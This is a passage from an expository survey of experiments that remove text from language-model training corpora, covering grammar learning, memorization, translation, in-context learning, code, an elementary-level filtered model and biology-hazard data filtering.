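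They set conditions that a model should meet before researchers derive new hypotheses from it. The model must have learned enough grammar to process the test sentences, and it must already distinguish known cases of the phenomenon. If the experiment teaches the model a new verb, the model must treat that word as a verb. It must also reproduce the results of earlier experiments with children.

Misra and Kim applied this procedure to datives, using small models trained on 4.2 million words of speech to American children. To test how the models handled real verbs, they used 26 verbs that occurred in only one dative form in the corpus, 12 of which allow both forms in English. The models scored the missing form higher for verbs that allow it than for verbs that do not, so they could partly distinguish accidental gaps from real restrictions.

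They then taught the models an invented verb, "pilk", from a single sentence such as "Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants", and measured how probable the verb became in the other dative form. For each form, they tried 756 combinations of features such as whether a participant was a pronoun, was alive or had already come up in the conversation.

These simulations led to two hypotheses. One is that children's willingness to use a new verb in the other form depends on whether the sentence they heard orders its participants by how prominent they are in the conversation. The other is that the participant right after the verb matters most. Misra and Kim designed laboratory experiments to test both with children.

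Misra and Kim's conditions are also a useful check on the preemption results. The models that Wang and colleagues trained preferred "Tommy made Mary laugh" to "Tommy laughed Mary", so they had the basic ability. But they did not show the preemption by individual verbs that experiments have found in people. Guo and colleagues cite five studies in which people learned small artificial languages, all of which supported preemption and three of which found no effect of entrenchment. Wang and colleagues propose experiments to test whether people also show preemption across verbs. The idea is worth testing, but under Misra and Kim's conditions, Wang and colleagues' models are a weak basis for predicting the result because they do not reproduce the better-established effect.

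The models' failure is also not evidence that children don't use preemption. To learn by preemption from "Mom made the baby laugh", a learner has to recognise that "Mom laughed the baby" would have described the same event. A child can often see the event, but these models had only the words. Wang and colleagues suggest adding CHILDES's notes on the children's surroundings, which they left out of training.

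Leong and Linzen present their frequency results as proof that a learner could acquire exceptions to the passive by tracking how often verbs occur in each construction. They leave open whether people rely on frequency to the same extent. Children know from experience what it means for something to be broken or moved, so meaning could matter more to them than it did to the models. Adults also often repeat a child's incorrect sentence in a corrected form, and the models never received this kind of feedback on their own mistakes.

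## Removing facts, documents and exact passages

A grammatical pattern recurs in thousands of sentences, but a fact may appear in only one document. To find out what a model learned from that document, an experimenter has to remove it from a corpus of millions and detect a very small difference between models trained with and without it.

### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the quantity that such an experiment measures. The counterfactual memorization of a training document is a model's expected performance on it after training with it, minus the expected performance after training without it:

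mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) when *S* contains *x*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) when *S* does not contain *x*]

Here *x* is the document, *S* is a random subset of the corpus, and *A*(*S*) is the model that training procedure *A* produces from it. *M* is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. E is the average over random subsets and the randomness in training. The score is like an accuracy delta for a single document with the sign reversed, so a positive score means that training on the document helped. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this definition.

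Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the same 2.1 million documents. Any given document was in the training text of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so the same 400 runs gave a score for every document. They decided against training pairs of models that differ in one document, because random variation between runs hides the effect of a single document and every document would need its own pair. They repeated the experiment for three corpora (news, general web pages and Wikipedia).

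The invented figures below show the calculation with eight models and two documents. Each number is the percentage of a document's tokens that a model predicted correctly, and bold marks the models trained on that document.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | **62** | **58** | 29 | 31 | 33 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Stock-options notice | 87 | **91** | 86 | 85 | **89** | 88 | 86 | 84 |

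For the news report, the average is 60 per cent with the document and 30 per cent without it, so its score is 0.30. For the notice, the averages are 90 and 86 per cent, so its score is only 0.04. The models predict the notice far better than the news report, but they predict it almost as well without training on it.

The real scores followed this pattern. A report about a Texas student whose school withdrew his suspension scored 0.28. An automatically generated notice about new stock options scored 0.04, because the corpus contained many others that differed only in company names, dates and prices. The highest scores, around 0.6, went to unusual text such as a recipe and an article printed entirely in capitals.

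Near-duplicates lower a document's score because models trained without the document may still train on them. If a document has one near-duplicate, a quarter of those models will have trained on the duplicate. With five near-duplicates, the share that trained on at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 per cent. Among news documents that had near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion parameters reduced its prediction error more sharply on training examples that had near-duplicates, so the lower scores do not mean that models remember repeated text less well.

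A low score can also mean that the models failed to learn the document. Some of the hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, scored low because even the models trained on them predicted them poorly. Interpreting a score therefore requires the two averages behind it. The scores are also higher than they would be for most large models, because Zhang and colleagues' models went through their training text 60 times, and memorization grew with each pass.

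Zhang and colleagues used the same 400 models to measure whether a document affects predictions on other text. They replaced *x* in the performance measure with a second document *x*′ and called the result counterfactual influence. The largest influences were between almost identical texts. A news agency's report on the former Pope Benedict's memoirs had an influence of 0.12 on nearly the same report from another website. The influence between two differently worded reports of a turkey recall was only 0.04, although the training report had a memorization score of 0.21.

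These models thus learned mostly wording from a single document. But the measure counts every token equally, and only a few tokens in a news report depend on knowing a particular fact, so a model could have learned which company recalled the turkey without much effect on the influence score.

### Passages that models complete after their removal

Removing a document's exact words is easier than removing a fact, because a program can search for them. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether deleting a passage from the corpus stops a model from producing it. They trained models of four sizes on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document. The models always chose the most probable next token, and the researchers collected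 the passages for which a model produced the next 25 tokens exactly. For each model, they deleted these passages from the corpus and trained a new model of the same size from scratch.

The filter moved a 50-token window along the corpus and deleted the window's text if it shared any *n*-gram (a run of *n* consecutive tokens) with a collected passage. With *n* = 50 it deleted only exact copies, while with *n* = 5 it deleted any window that had five consecutive tokens in common with a passage. The table shows the percentage of collected passages that the retrained models still completed word for word.

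| Parameters | Passages collected | *n* = 50 | *n* = 20 | *n* = 10 | *n* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 76,648 | 47.9 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1 | 9.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

With exact copies removed, the models still completed at least 40 per cent of the passages. This share was similar at every model size, but larger models started with more passages, so the number still completed rose from about 37,000 for the smallest model to about 72,000 for the largest.

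Many passages survived the exact filter because the corpus contained near-duplicates. For example, one passage quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, on the right to a speedy trial. The corpus also contained a copy without the comma after "prosecutions" and another that spelled "wherein" as two words. A single different token gets a copy past the exact filter but hardly affects what a model learns from it.

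Other passages came from templates. A genealogy website used the same sentences on every surname page, so the retrained model completed the page for "Newland" by using sentences it had learned from other surnames' pages and copying the name from the prompt. Presentations on another website began by giving their title twice, so the model could copy the repeated title.

A third group of texts was predictable even without a copy or a template on the same subject in the training data. Models trained on data that had passed the strictest filter still continued the alphabet, the ten times table and a list of consecutive dates. Almost all of the 21 examples Liu and colleagues print for that filter are repetitions or standard series, while those for the exact filter are mostly templates and widely copied text.

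Nobody knows how many passages belong to each group. Searching the whole corpus for near-duplicates took so much computation that Liu and colleagues did it for only six passages, two for each of the three weaker filters, and they found near-duplicates for all six. Stricter filters left a larger share of predictable patterns according to three indirect measures, including another language model's judgement. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model reconstructing a passage in a more creative way.

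The strictest filter also removed about 31 per cent of the corpus, because many five-token sequences are ordinary English. The study had no control with the same amount of text removed at random, so the loss of other text may account for part of the last drop, from about 2.6 to 1.1 per cent in the 1.6-billion-parameter model. It cannot explain the larger drop from 40 to 2.6 per cent, because the filter with *n* = 10 removed less than 2 per cent of the corpus.

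### How many passages the full-corpus model would complete

Liu and colleagues selected only passages that the original models completed, so those models necessarily scored 100 per cent. A second model trained on the full corpus with a different seed would probably fail on some of these passages. If it completed 80 per cent, for example, the filter would account for only 40 of the 60 points lost after the exact removal. The study did not include this comparison.

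In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in removing exact passages, as one of ten experiments in a single training run. They used OLMo-2-1B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data. They sampled 1,000 passages that the model completed word for word after 90,000 training steps. They then trained a new model on 210 billion tokens, with the same initial parameters and the same order of text, but replaced every training sequence that contained one of the passages.

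The new model still completed 74.4 per cent of the passages according to the paper's main text, or more than 60 per cent according to its supplement. Both figures are higher than the 40 per cent that Liu and colleagues found. Many of the passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in a great number of slightly different versions. The new model also trained on six times as much text as Liu and colleagues' models, so its training data could include more of these versions. Either the type of passage or the amount of text could explain the higher share.

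Bordt and Pawelczyk also tested checkpoints (saved copies) of the full-corpus model from different points in training. The share of the 1,000 passages that it completed varied between checkpoints and was highest at step 90,000, the checkpoint they had used to choose the passages. A model can therefore stop completing a passage that is still in the corpus, and part of the decline in a filtered model reflects this natural variation. The fair comparison is between the filtered and full-corpus models at the same later step.

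These results matter for machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget part of its training data. Researchers usually judge unlearning methods by how closely the resulting model resembles one retrained without that data. Liu and colleagues point out that even the retrained model may produce the text someone wanted to suppress.

### The effect of a single example

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, ran the experiment that Zhang and colleagues had considered impractical. They dealt with the noise by making the paired models identical up to the change. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds in each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 text sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new sequence contained a 194-token passage about Jimmie Nicol (whose name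 occurs four times in the corpus), a similar passage about an invented person called Gizmo Harrington, or random characters. In the fourth condition, they replaced nothing.

The experiment measured what a model had learned from a passage by comparing it with the model of the same seed that had trained on the other passage. Fifty steps after the change, the model that had trained on a passage predicted it better than the other model did, by 0.039 nats per token for Harrington and 0.044 for Nicol. A nat is a unit of surprisal based on natural logarithms, and a difference of 0.039 nats means that the model gave each token about 4 per cent more probability on average. The difference had the same direction for all eight seeds.

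At the end of training, Speck and Shepard no longer detected a difference for either passage. The estimates were +0.0095 nats for Harrington and −0.0093 for Nicol, both compatible with zero. To show how large an effect this result can rule out, they calculated the minimum detectable effect, the true difference that the experiment would detect 80 per cent of the time. It was 0.025 nats for Harrington and 0.079 for Nicol.

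The evidence that the early advantage faded is better for Harrington than for Nicol. If the Harrington passage had kept its early advantage of 0.039 nats, the experiment would probably have detected it. The Nicol passage could have kept its whole advantage of 0.044 nats undetected, and either passage could have kept a quarter of its advantage undetected. These measurements were exploratory because Speck and Shepard had preregistered a different comparison.

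A larger experiment suggests that a small trace usually does remain. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training rather than training from scratch. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents similar in source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training text. They then compared the resulting model with the one the Allen Institute had released, which had trained on the same text in the same order without the insertions.

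For 4,832 of the pairs, neither document had been in the earlier training text, and Banaei and colleagues inserted the chosen one once. By the end of the stage, the inserted documents had gained 0.0221 nats per token more than their partners. This difference is slightly smaller than the smallest that Speck and Shepard could reliably detect, so the two results do not conflict. Banaei and colleagues could detect it because they averaged over thousands of documents.

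Forgetting was also substantial. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps kept at most 21 per cent of their highest measured effect, while those inserted after step 20,000 kept up to 82 per cent. The early documents had a larger initial effect because the training procedure makes larger adjustments at the start of this stage. Early and late documents therefore ended with similar effects, and someone who examined only the finished model might have concluded that no forgetting had occurred.

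Repetition mattered much more than timing. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats per token for an arXiv paper inserted once to 0.73 for papers inserted 32 times. If the same proportion holds when text is removed instead of added, a filter that finds 31 of 32 copies would leave a small effect.

Even arXiv papers that had not been inserted gained 0.042 nats per token, because the model had trained on many other arXiv papers that the released model had not. Papers inserted once gained a further 0.023 from their own presence, so nearly two thirds of their total gain came from the rest of the intervention, mainly from other papers. In a simple comparison of the two models, all of the gain would have appeared to come from the paper itself.

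Speck and Shepard encountered a similar problem. At the end of training, models that had trained on one passage differed from models without any inserted passage by 0.052 nats on the passage they had not trained on. Replacing a single sequence had caused small changes throughout the model that were unrelated to its content. By one measure of distance between the final parameters, the replacement moved a model 44 per cent as far as a new seed would have, and random characters moved it about as far as the passages did. Even for a single document, the control should therefore be a matched random removal rather than the intact corpus.

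Even with such a control, an experimenter can learn little from the result for one document. Banaei and colleagues tried to identify the individual documents they had inserted. With a single threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other documents, they found only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones. But 13 matched pairs were enough, in four cases out of five, to detect that they had inserted a whole set. An experimenter studying what a certain kind of document contributes should therefore remove a set of them and average the results.

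### Which facts the rest of the corpus can supply

Predicting a document's wording differs from knowing the facts in it, so a test of factual knowledge has to ask for the fact in new words. An experiment that removes a fact has to remove every statement of it, however phrased, which is extremely hard for well-known facts. Zhang and colleagues give "Paris is a city in France" as an example of general knowledge that their score does not capture, since removing any one document that mentions it makes no difference.

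Invented facts avoid this problem, because the experimenter knows everywhere they occur. In another part of their training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk took four texts about fictional subjects, such as the 40th government of Mars, and had a language model write 10,000 paraphrases of each. Every 1,000 steps, a program tested the model being trained on questions about the texts and adjusted how many paraphrases to add. At the end of training, the model answered 25 per cent of the questions correctly.

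The original OLMo-2-1B, which had trained on none of these texts, gave the correct answers a very low probability. Bordt and Pawelczyk had made the questions so specific that a model could hardly answer them without the texts. The rest of the corpus contains no indirect evidence of when the fictional government took office, for example. The program also used a lot of data to teach the facts, adding 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million for each of the four texts. This is only a rough guide to what real facts require, because the program aimed for slow, steady improvement and the paraphrases may have been less informative than natural text.

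Real facts are often easier to recover. One passage that Liu and colleagues' models completed after its removal came from a page of facts about Manada Gap, Pennsylvania. The prompt ended just before the time zone, and the model correctly continued with Eastern time. It did not need any text about Manada Gap, because all of Pennsylvania is in the same zone and it could have learned the answer from pages about other places in the state. The same reasoning would be less reliable for a town in Tennessee, which has two time zones, and would not help with the town's founding date.

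The model also correctly continued a list of the first American presidents and their years in office after the strictest filter, which should have deleted any text sharing five consecutive tokens with the list. If the filter worked as described, the model must have learned the names and dates from text that arranged them differently. That text still stated the facts, though a search for exact wording could not find it, so the model did not infer them in the sense that it did with Manada Gap. A model may also be able to recover a fact from hints scattered over several documents, none of which states it.

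A model can infer a grammatical rule from related examples, much as it can infer the time zone of Manada Gap. Patil and colleagues' filtered models could still learn from other nouns how verbs agree with "woman", because the rule applies to thousands of words and the remaining examples supply most of what the removed ones would have taught. An arbitrary fact, such as the date of a town's founding, has no other examples. If a filtered model still knows such a fact, the filter probably missed a statement of it, whereas a filtered model that still follows a grammatical rule may well have inferred it.

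Language also has arbitrary facts, such as irregular verb forms, so the difference is not strictly between facts and grammar. A learner who had seen every other English verb but never "went" could not know that it is the past tense of "go".

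## Removing the text thought to support an ordinary capability

A model can learn when a town was founded from a single page, but it builds up an ability such as translation from many texts, most of them written for other purposes. An experimenter therefore first has to guess which kind of text is responsible. Researchers have tested such guesses for translation, learning from examples in a prompt, and reasoning. One team instead removed from the corpus everything that American schools teach after Grade 5, when pupils are about 11.

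### Translation

Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM (2022) could translate between English and many other languages, although its developers had not deliberately trained it on translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster suspected that it had learned from translations that happened to be in its training text, such as web pages with the same paragraph in English and French.

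To find translated sentences, the team used a program that labels the language of each token, and picked out passages with long enough runs in two languages. A second program compared the sentences in these passages and paired those that were close in meaning. The search found over 30 million translated sentence pairs between English and 44 other languages, although only 0.34 per cent of passages contained one.

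Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models from scratch on about 105 billion tokens of PaLM's text. They replaced whatever they removed, so each filtered corpus was the same size as the full one. The table shows the models' BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples in the prompt. BLEU measures how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

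| Text removed | Replacement | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Translations (0.5% of the corpus) | Other bilingual text | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual text | Text in a single foreign language | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All non-English text | English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations lowered the smaller model's score by well over half, but the larger model's by only 1.8 points. With five example translations in the prompt, the smaller model lost 5.9 points and the larger one 3.0. Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of weak evidence, such as similarities between languages that share an alphabet, and of foreign text that the filters missed.

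The larger model trained on English alone could translate only from languages in the Latin alphabet. This fits both explanations, because a language classifier probably also mistakes French for English more easily than it does Russian.

Filtering can miss a lot of text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, estimated that six supposedly English corpora each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. C4, one of the six, was about 0.22 per cent non-English even though its makers had filtered it for English. At that rate, the English corpus that Briakou and colleagues used would contain about 230 million non-English tokens.

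Blevins and Zettlemoyer compared languages in existing models rather than retraining any. For RoBERTa (2019), the amount of a language in the training text correlated at about 0.6 with the model's accuracy at labelling parts of speech in that language. For T5 (2020), which trained on C4, the correlation was only 0.13, partly because T5 cannot represent some alphabets properly. They consider it nearly impossible to train a large model on English alone.

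Later work restored parts of the removed text, which shows more directly which parts matter. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing all bilingual text lowered average BLEU from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the translated documents, which were 10 to 17 per cent of the bilingual text, raised it to 20.2. Restoring only the text that switches between languages, which was 72 per cent, raised it to 12.4.

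Much of the drop in BLEU came from models answering in the wrong language. When prompted to translate into German, models trained without the translated documents answered in German only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with more than 85 per cent for the others. Their German was also worse, scoring 18.5 BLEU instead of 25.1.

The timing of translations in training also matters. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model given translations only at the start of training completely lost its ability to translate after they ran out.

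### Learning from examples in the prompt

If a prompt lists "fly, flew" and "sing, sang" and then gives "draw", a language model will often continue with "drew". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the prompt without further training. Ordinary text rarely contains such lists of solved examples. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* that models learn the skill from parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases that follow a similar pattern in the same stretch of text. One of their examples pairs "mortality rates again in 2015" with "infant mortality in 2013".

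This category is too broad for a search pattern, so Chen and colleagues used a language model as the detector. They trained the smallest GPT-2 model (2019) for one step on earlier phrases in a text and measured how much this helped it predict the last token of a later phrase:

strength = log P(last token, after the step) − log P(last token, before the step)

For example, if the probability rose from 0.10 to 0.12, the strength would be log 1.2, or about 0.18. A high value suggests that the phrases share a pattern.

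In the highest-scoring pairs, they then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token. As a control, they replaced the same number of tokens at random positions. They could not afford to train from scratch, so they took already trained GPT-2 models, with between 117 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and trained them further on the altered text.

The test had nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a word, with 64 to 128 examples in each prompt. Disrupting the parallel structures reduced the models' accuracy above chance by 51 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the control. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each task instead, the two groups did equally well. The disruption therefore left the models able to do the tasks but worse at learning them from a prompt. The effect was smaller in larger models. Compared with training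 on clean text, the smallest model lost 71 per cent of its accuracy above chance, and the two largest lost 37 and 38 per cent.

The experiment started with GPT-2 models that could already learn from prompts, so it was not controlled rearing. It shows that training on altered text can damage that ability, but not that a model needs parallel structures to acquire it.

The random tokens also added evidence against the patterns. Repeatedly putting a random word where a pattern should continue trains a model to stop relying on patterns, and Chen and colleagues chose this method so that the models would unlearn the skill. The control lacks most of this effect, because a token at a random position usually does not complete a pattern. A cleaner experiment would train models from scratch without having them predict the targeted tokens, which would remove evidence for the patterns without adding evidence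 against them.

### Reasoning and code

Computer programs follow strict rules and combine the same elements in many ways, so training on them might improve a model's reasoning in ordinary language. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code did better on most reasoning tasks than models trained on text alone. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) that the model trained on text and code was given about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models about 26.5 billion, and that some training settings also differed.

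An experimenter who removes code from a corpus has to decide what, if anything, replaces it. Petty and colleagues used two designs, with 374-million-parameter models and five seeds for each corpus. In the first, every corpus had 132 billion tokens, of which between 0 and 90 per cent were code. Adding code meant removing ordinary text, so either change could explain a difference between models. In the second, they kept 132 billion tokens of ordinary text and added code, up to half of the total. Because this made the corpus larger, they also trained models on equally large corpora without code.

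In both designs, code helped with tasks whose answers have a formal structure. The models learned to convert sentences into a logical notation and were then tested on familiar structures in new positions, such as "on the mat" attached to a subject after appearing only with objects. In the first design, the fitted trend rose by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code. Multiple-choice arithmetic improved until code made up 40 to 50 per cent of the corpus and then declined.

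More code lowered scores on general knowledge, on inferring what a speaker implies and on turning active sentences into passive ones. These scores also fell in the second design, so a shortage of ordinary text cannot fully explain the drop.

Petty and colleagues conclude that code helps on balance, but the test they describe in most detail supports a weaker claim. In the first design, code strongly helped some multiple-choice tasks and made the effects more varied, but its average effect across those tasks was not statistically significant. Petty and colleagues report that Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions with models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters. Those models also lost world knowledge as the share of code rose, and did worse on language tasks when it exceeded 25 per cent.

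Experiments since then have not shown a general benefit for reasoning either. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared 1-billion-parameter models trained on corpora that were 25, 35 or 45 per cent code. Models trained with a larger share of code tended to score lower on two tests of everyday physical reasoning (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) but higher on a test of social reasoning (0.51). These correlations are weak evidence because they are based on only three shares, and they don't measure how many points a model gained or lost.

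*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) trained models of several sizes from scratch on a much larger corpus of 10 trillion tokens. With the total amount of training text fixed, increasing the share of code lowered performance on tasks that require knowledge, and especially on mathematical reasoning.

This seems to contradict the arithmetic gains that Petty and colleagues found, but choosing the product of two numbers from a list is a much narrower skill than mathematical reasoning. The replaced text may also have differed. Code could help with arithmetic if it replaces general web pages but do harm if it replaces mathematical text, so the effect of removing code depends on what takes its place.

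### A model with an elementary-school education

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) removed many subjects and skills at once. They filtered FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, to exclude anything above Grade 5, and trained a 5-billion-parameter model from scratch on the resulting 88-billion-token corpus. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size in the same way on unfiltered pages.

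The filter first discarded documents in which more than 5 per cent of the words were ones that people usually learn after age 12. Two classifiers, trained on grade levels that Google's Gemini model had assigned to sample documents, then removed most of the remaining advanced text. A further search deleted documents with notation such as exponents and algebraic equations.

Finally, Li and colleagues compared how often each word occurred in the advanced text and in the text they had kept:

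score = log₂(frequency in advanced text ÷ frequency in kept text)

A word that is eight times as frequent in advanced text scores 3. The researchers excluded further documents containing high-scoring words. They built the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, from the filtered text alone so that its vocabulary would not contain traces of the removed material.

Li and colleagues tested the filter on 460 passages from schoolbooks and recommended reading. It kept none of the passages above Grade 5 and about 35 per cent of the others. They had also used this collection to choose the filter's first stage, so their test on a separate collection is better evidence. In that test, the filter kept 2.5 per cent of 6,000 passages for higher grades, or about 150, and the team found clearly advanced concepts in only three of them.

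Li and colleagues also searched the filtered corpus for 126 technical phrases from the curriculum for higher grades, such as "kinetic energy", and found that 0.09 per cent of passages contained at least one. If these passages are of average length, they contain about 80 million tokens, almost as many as the entire corpus that Patil and colleagues used to study grammar. Most of these passages may mention the concept only in passing, but they could still teach the model something about it.

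The filtered model can answer simple questions about magnets and gravity and solve many elementary arithmetic problems. It described Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, as "a cat with two faces", and it gives such answers without any sign of uncertainty. On science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it was much less accurate on topics taught after Grade 5 than on earlier ones, while the full-corpus model did about equally well on both.

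In mathematics, the gap between the two models widened gradually with grade level. It was small up to Grade 6 and large in Grade 8. After some training on how to answer questions, the filtered model solved 34 per cent of problems up to Grade 5 and 6 per cent of harder ones.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the filtered model could solve a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. The main text reports that it solved fewer than half as many Grade 8 problems as the full-corpus model, but an appendix gives about two thirds. Either figure leaves a clear gap, but if the appendix is right, the filter removed considerably less of the ability than single-attempt scores suggest.

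Larger models did not close the gap. Li and colleagues trained filtered and full-corpus models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. The larger filtered models did better on elementary problems and somewhat better on Grade 6 and 7 problems, but no better on Grade 8 problems. At the smallest size, the filtered model outscored the full-corpus model on elementary problems, presumably because it had trained only on simpler material.

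Two attempts to restore the missing skills also had little success. Worked examples in the prompt left accuracy on advanced problems unchanged, at about 6 per cent. The second attempt used reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and training reinforces correct solutions. Practising on problems from all grades helped the filtered model no more than practising on elementary problems, although it considerably improved the full-corpus model. This training was brief compared with pretraining, so a longer course might achieve more.

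Full-corpus models of this size are not good at advanced mathematics either. In a side experiment with 2-billion-parameter models, the full-corpus model solved 4.6 per cent of the problems above Grade 5 and the filtered model 1.1 per cent. When both processed numbers one digit at a time, they solved 10.3 and 1.8 per cent respectively. The full-corpus model clearly did better, but a stronger one would give a better measure of how much ability the removed text provides.

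The filter also changed the style of the corpus. In the schoolbook test, it rejected about 65 per cent of the genuine elementary passages. The rejected passages averaged 21.7 words per sentence, compared with 13.3 for those it kept. Li and colleagues made sure the advanced test problems were no harder to read than the elementary ones, so difficult wording does not explain the low scores. But the filtered model had trained on fewer long explanations, which could weaken its reasoning over several steps. To separate this effect from that of removing advanced material, an experimenter could train another model on advanced material rewritten in short, simple sentences.

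### Where the text behind a capability begins and ends

Linguists can usually agree on whether a sentence contains a particular construction, but there is no similar test for whether a document teaches mathematics. Li and colleagues found that one type of Grade 6 problem in their test was effectively the same as a Grade 3 problem. It was labeled as an equations problem, but its questions asked how many grapes a farmer had left after selling some. They excluded it because the filtered model would otherwise have received credit for advanced mathematics when it was only subtracting.

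The boundary of code is also unclear, because programs contain comments in ordinary English and web pages contain pieces of code. Petty and colleagues did not separate these, so their corpus with "0 per cent code" probably contained some code.

Removing the collections labelled as code can give misleading results. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), an already trained model received further training in mathematics, with a small amount of general training text mixed in, partly to preserve its coding ability. Accuracy on coding tests rose from 16.5 to 18.7 per cent when the three designated code collections were removed from this mixture. This does not show that a model learns programming better without code, because the model had already learned to code and the remaining collections could still contain code.

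Translation raises the same difficulty even when nobody includes translations on purpose. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) was trained on separate collections in nine languages, and those collections still contained small amounts of translated text.

Several kinds of text may also support the same skill. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) left out one collection at a time and measured how well the resulting models predicted text about code, mathematics and general knowledge. Removing FineWeb-Edu, a collection of general educational pages, worsened prediction the most across the three areas. Removing only the specialised code or mathematics collections would have left this source in place.

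Misra and Mahowald removed all the candidate sources for one construction together, but this is much harder to do for mathematics. They could delete every instance of "a few days" and still have an ordinary English corpus, whereas a corpus without anything that might teach mathematics would also lack much of its text on science, finance and everyday counting. A model trained on that corpus could then do badly on a mathematics test because it couldn't understand the questions. Experiments on medical or hazardous knowledge involve the same choice between a narrow filter that leaves other sources in place and a broad one that removes much else.

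A cutoff date is a much clearer boundary. Li and colleagues compare their model with Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained on English text from before 1931. If the dates are correct, that corpus should contain nothing about later discoveries. But it still contains advanced mathematics, because a cutoff date can't exclude skills that people already had.

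## Removing hazardous knowledge and text about AI

AI developers worry that a capable language model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. One precaution is to delete text on such subjects before training. To test whether this works, safety researchers have run some of the largest removal experiments to date. Most removed text about biology or medicine, and one removed text about AI.

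### Biology in a 550-billion-token corpus

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025; presented at a conference in 2026) studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, but a few hundred steps of further training can undo them. O'Brien and colleagues expected dangerous knowledge to be much harder to bring out of a model that had never learned it.

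The experiment used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test, written by experts, of knowledge related to biological threats but not dangerous in itself. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the same subjects, which the test's makers also supply. In the first stage of filtering, a program flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. It flagged 8.42 per cent of the documents for the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent of those for the final phase, which used more specialised text.

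A word list can't distinguish a laboratory method from advice about covering your cough. An optional second stage therefore used a classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to check the flagged documents and keep those it rated harmless. This lowered the share removed from the final phase to 4.96 per cent.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Filtering left less text, so the team repeated a little of it to match the amount used for the full-corpus model.

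A model can score 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter versions. The first keeps only the 868 questions that at least one of three other language models got wrong when given the answer options alone. The second presents each option separately and takes the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, after correcting for length, as the model's answer. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on both. The last column of the table averages four tests of general knowledge and language.

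| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Multiple choice (%) | Answers scored separately (%) | General tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

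All four filtered models were close to chance when the answers were scored separately, but on the multiple-choice version they lost only a third to a half of the full-corpus model's margin over chance. They may have kept some of the target knowledge or ruled out wrong options using general knowledge and clues in the wording.

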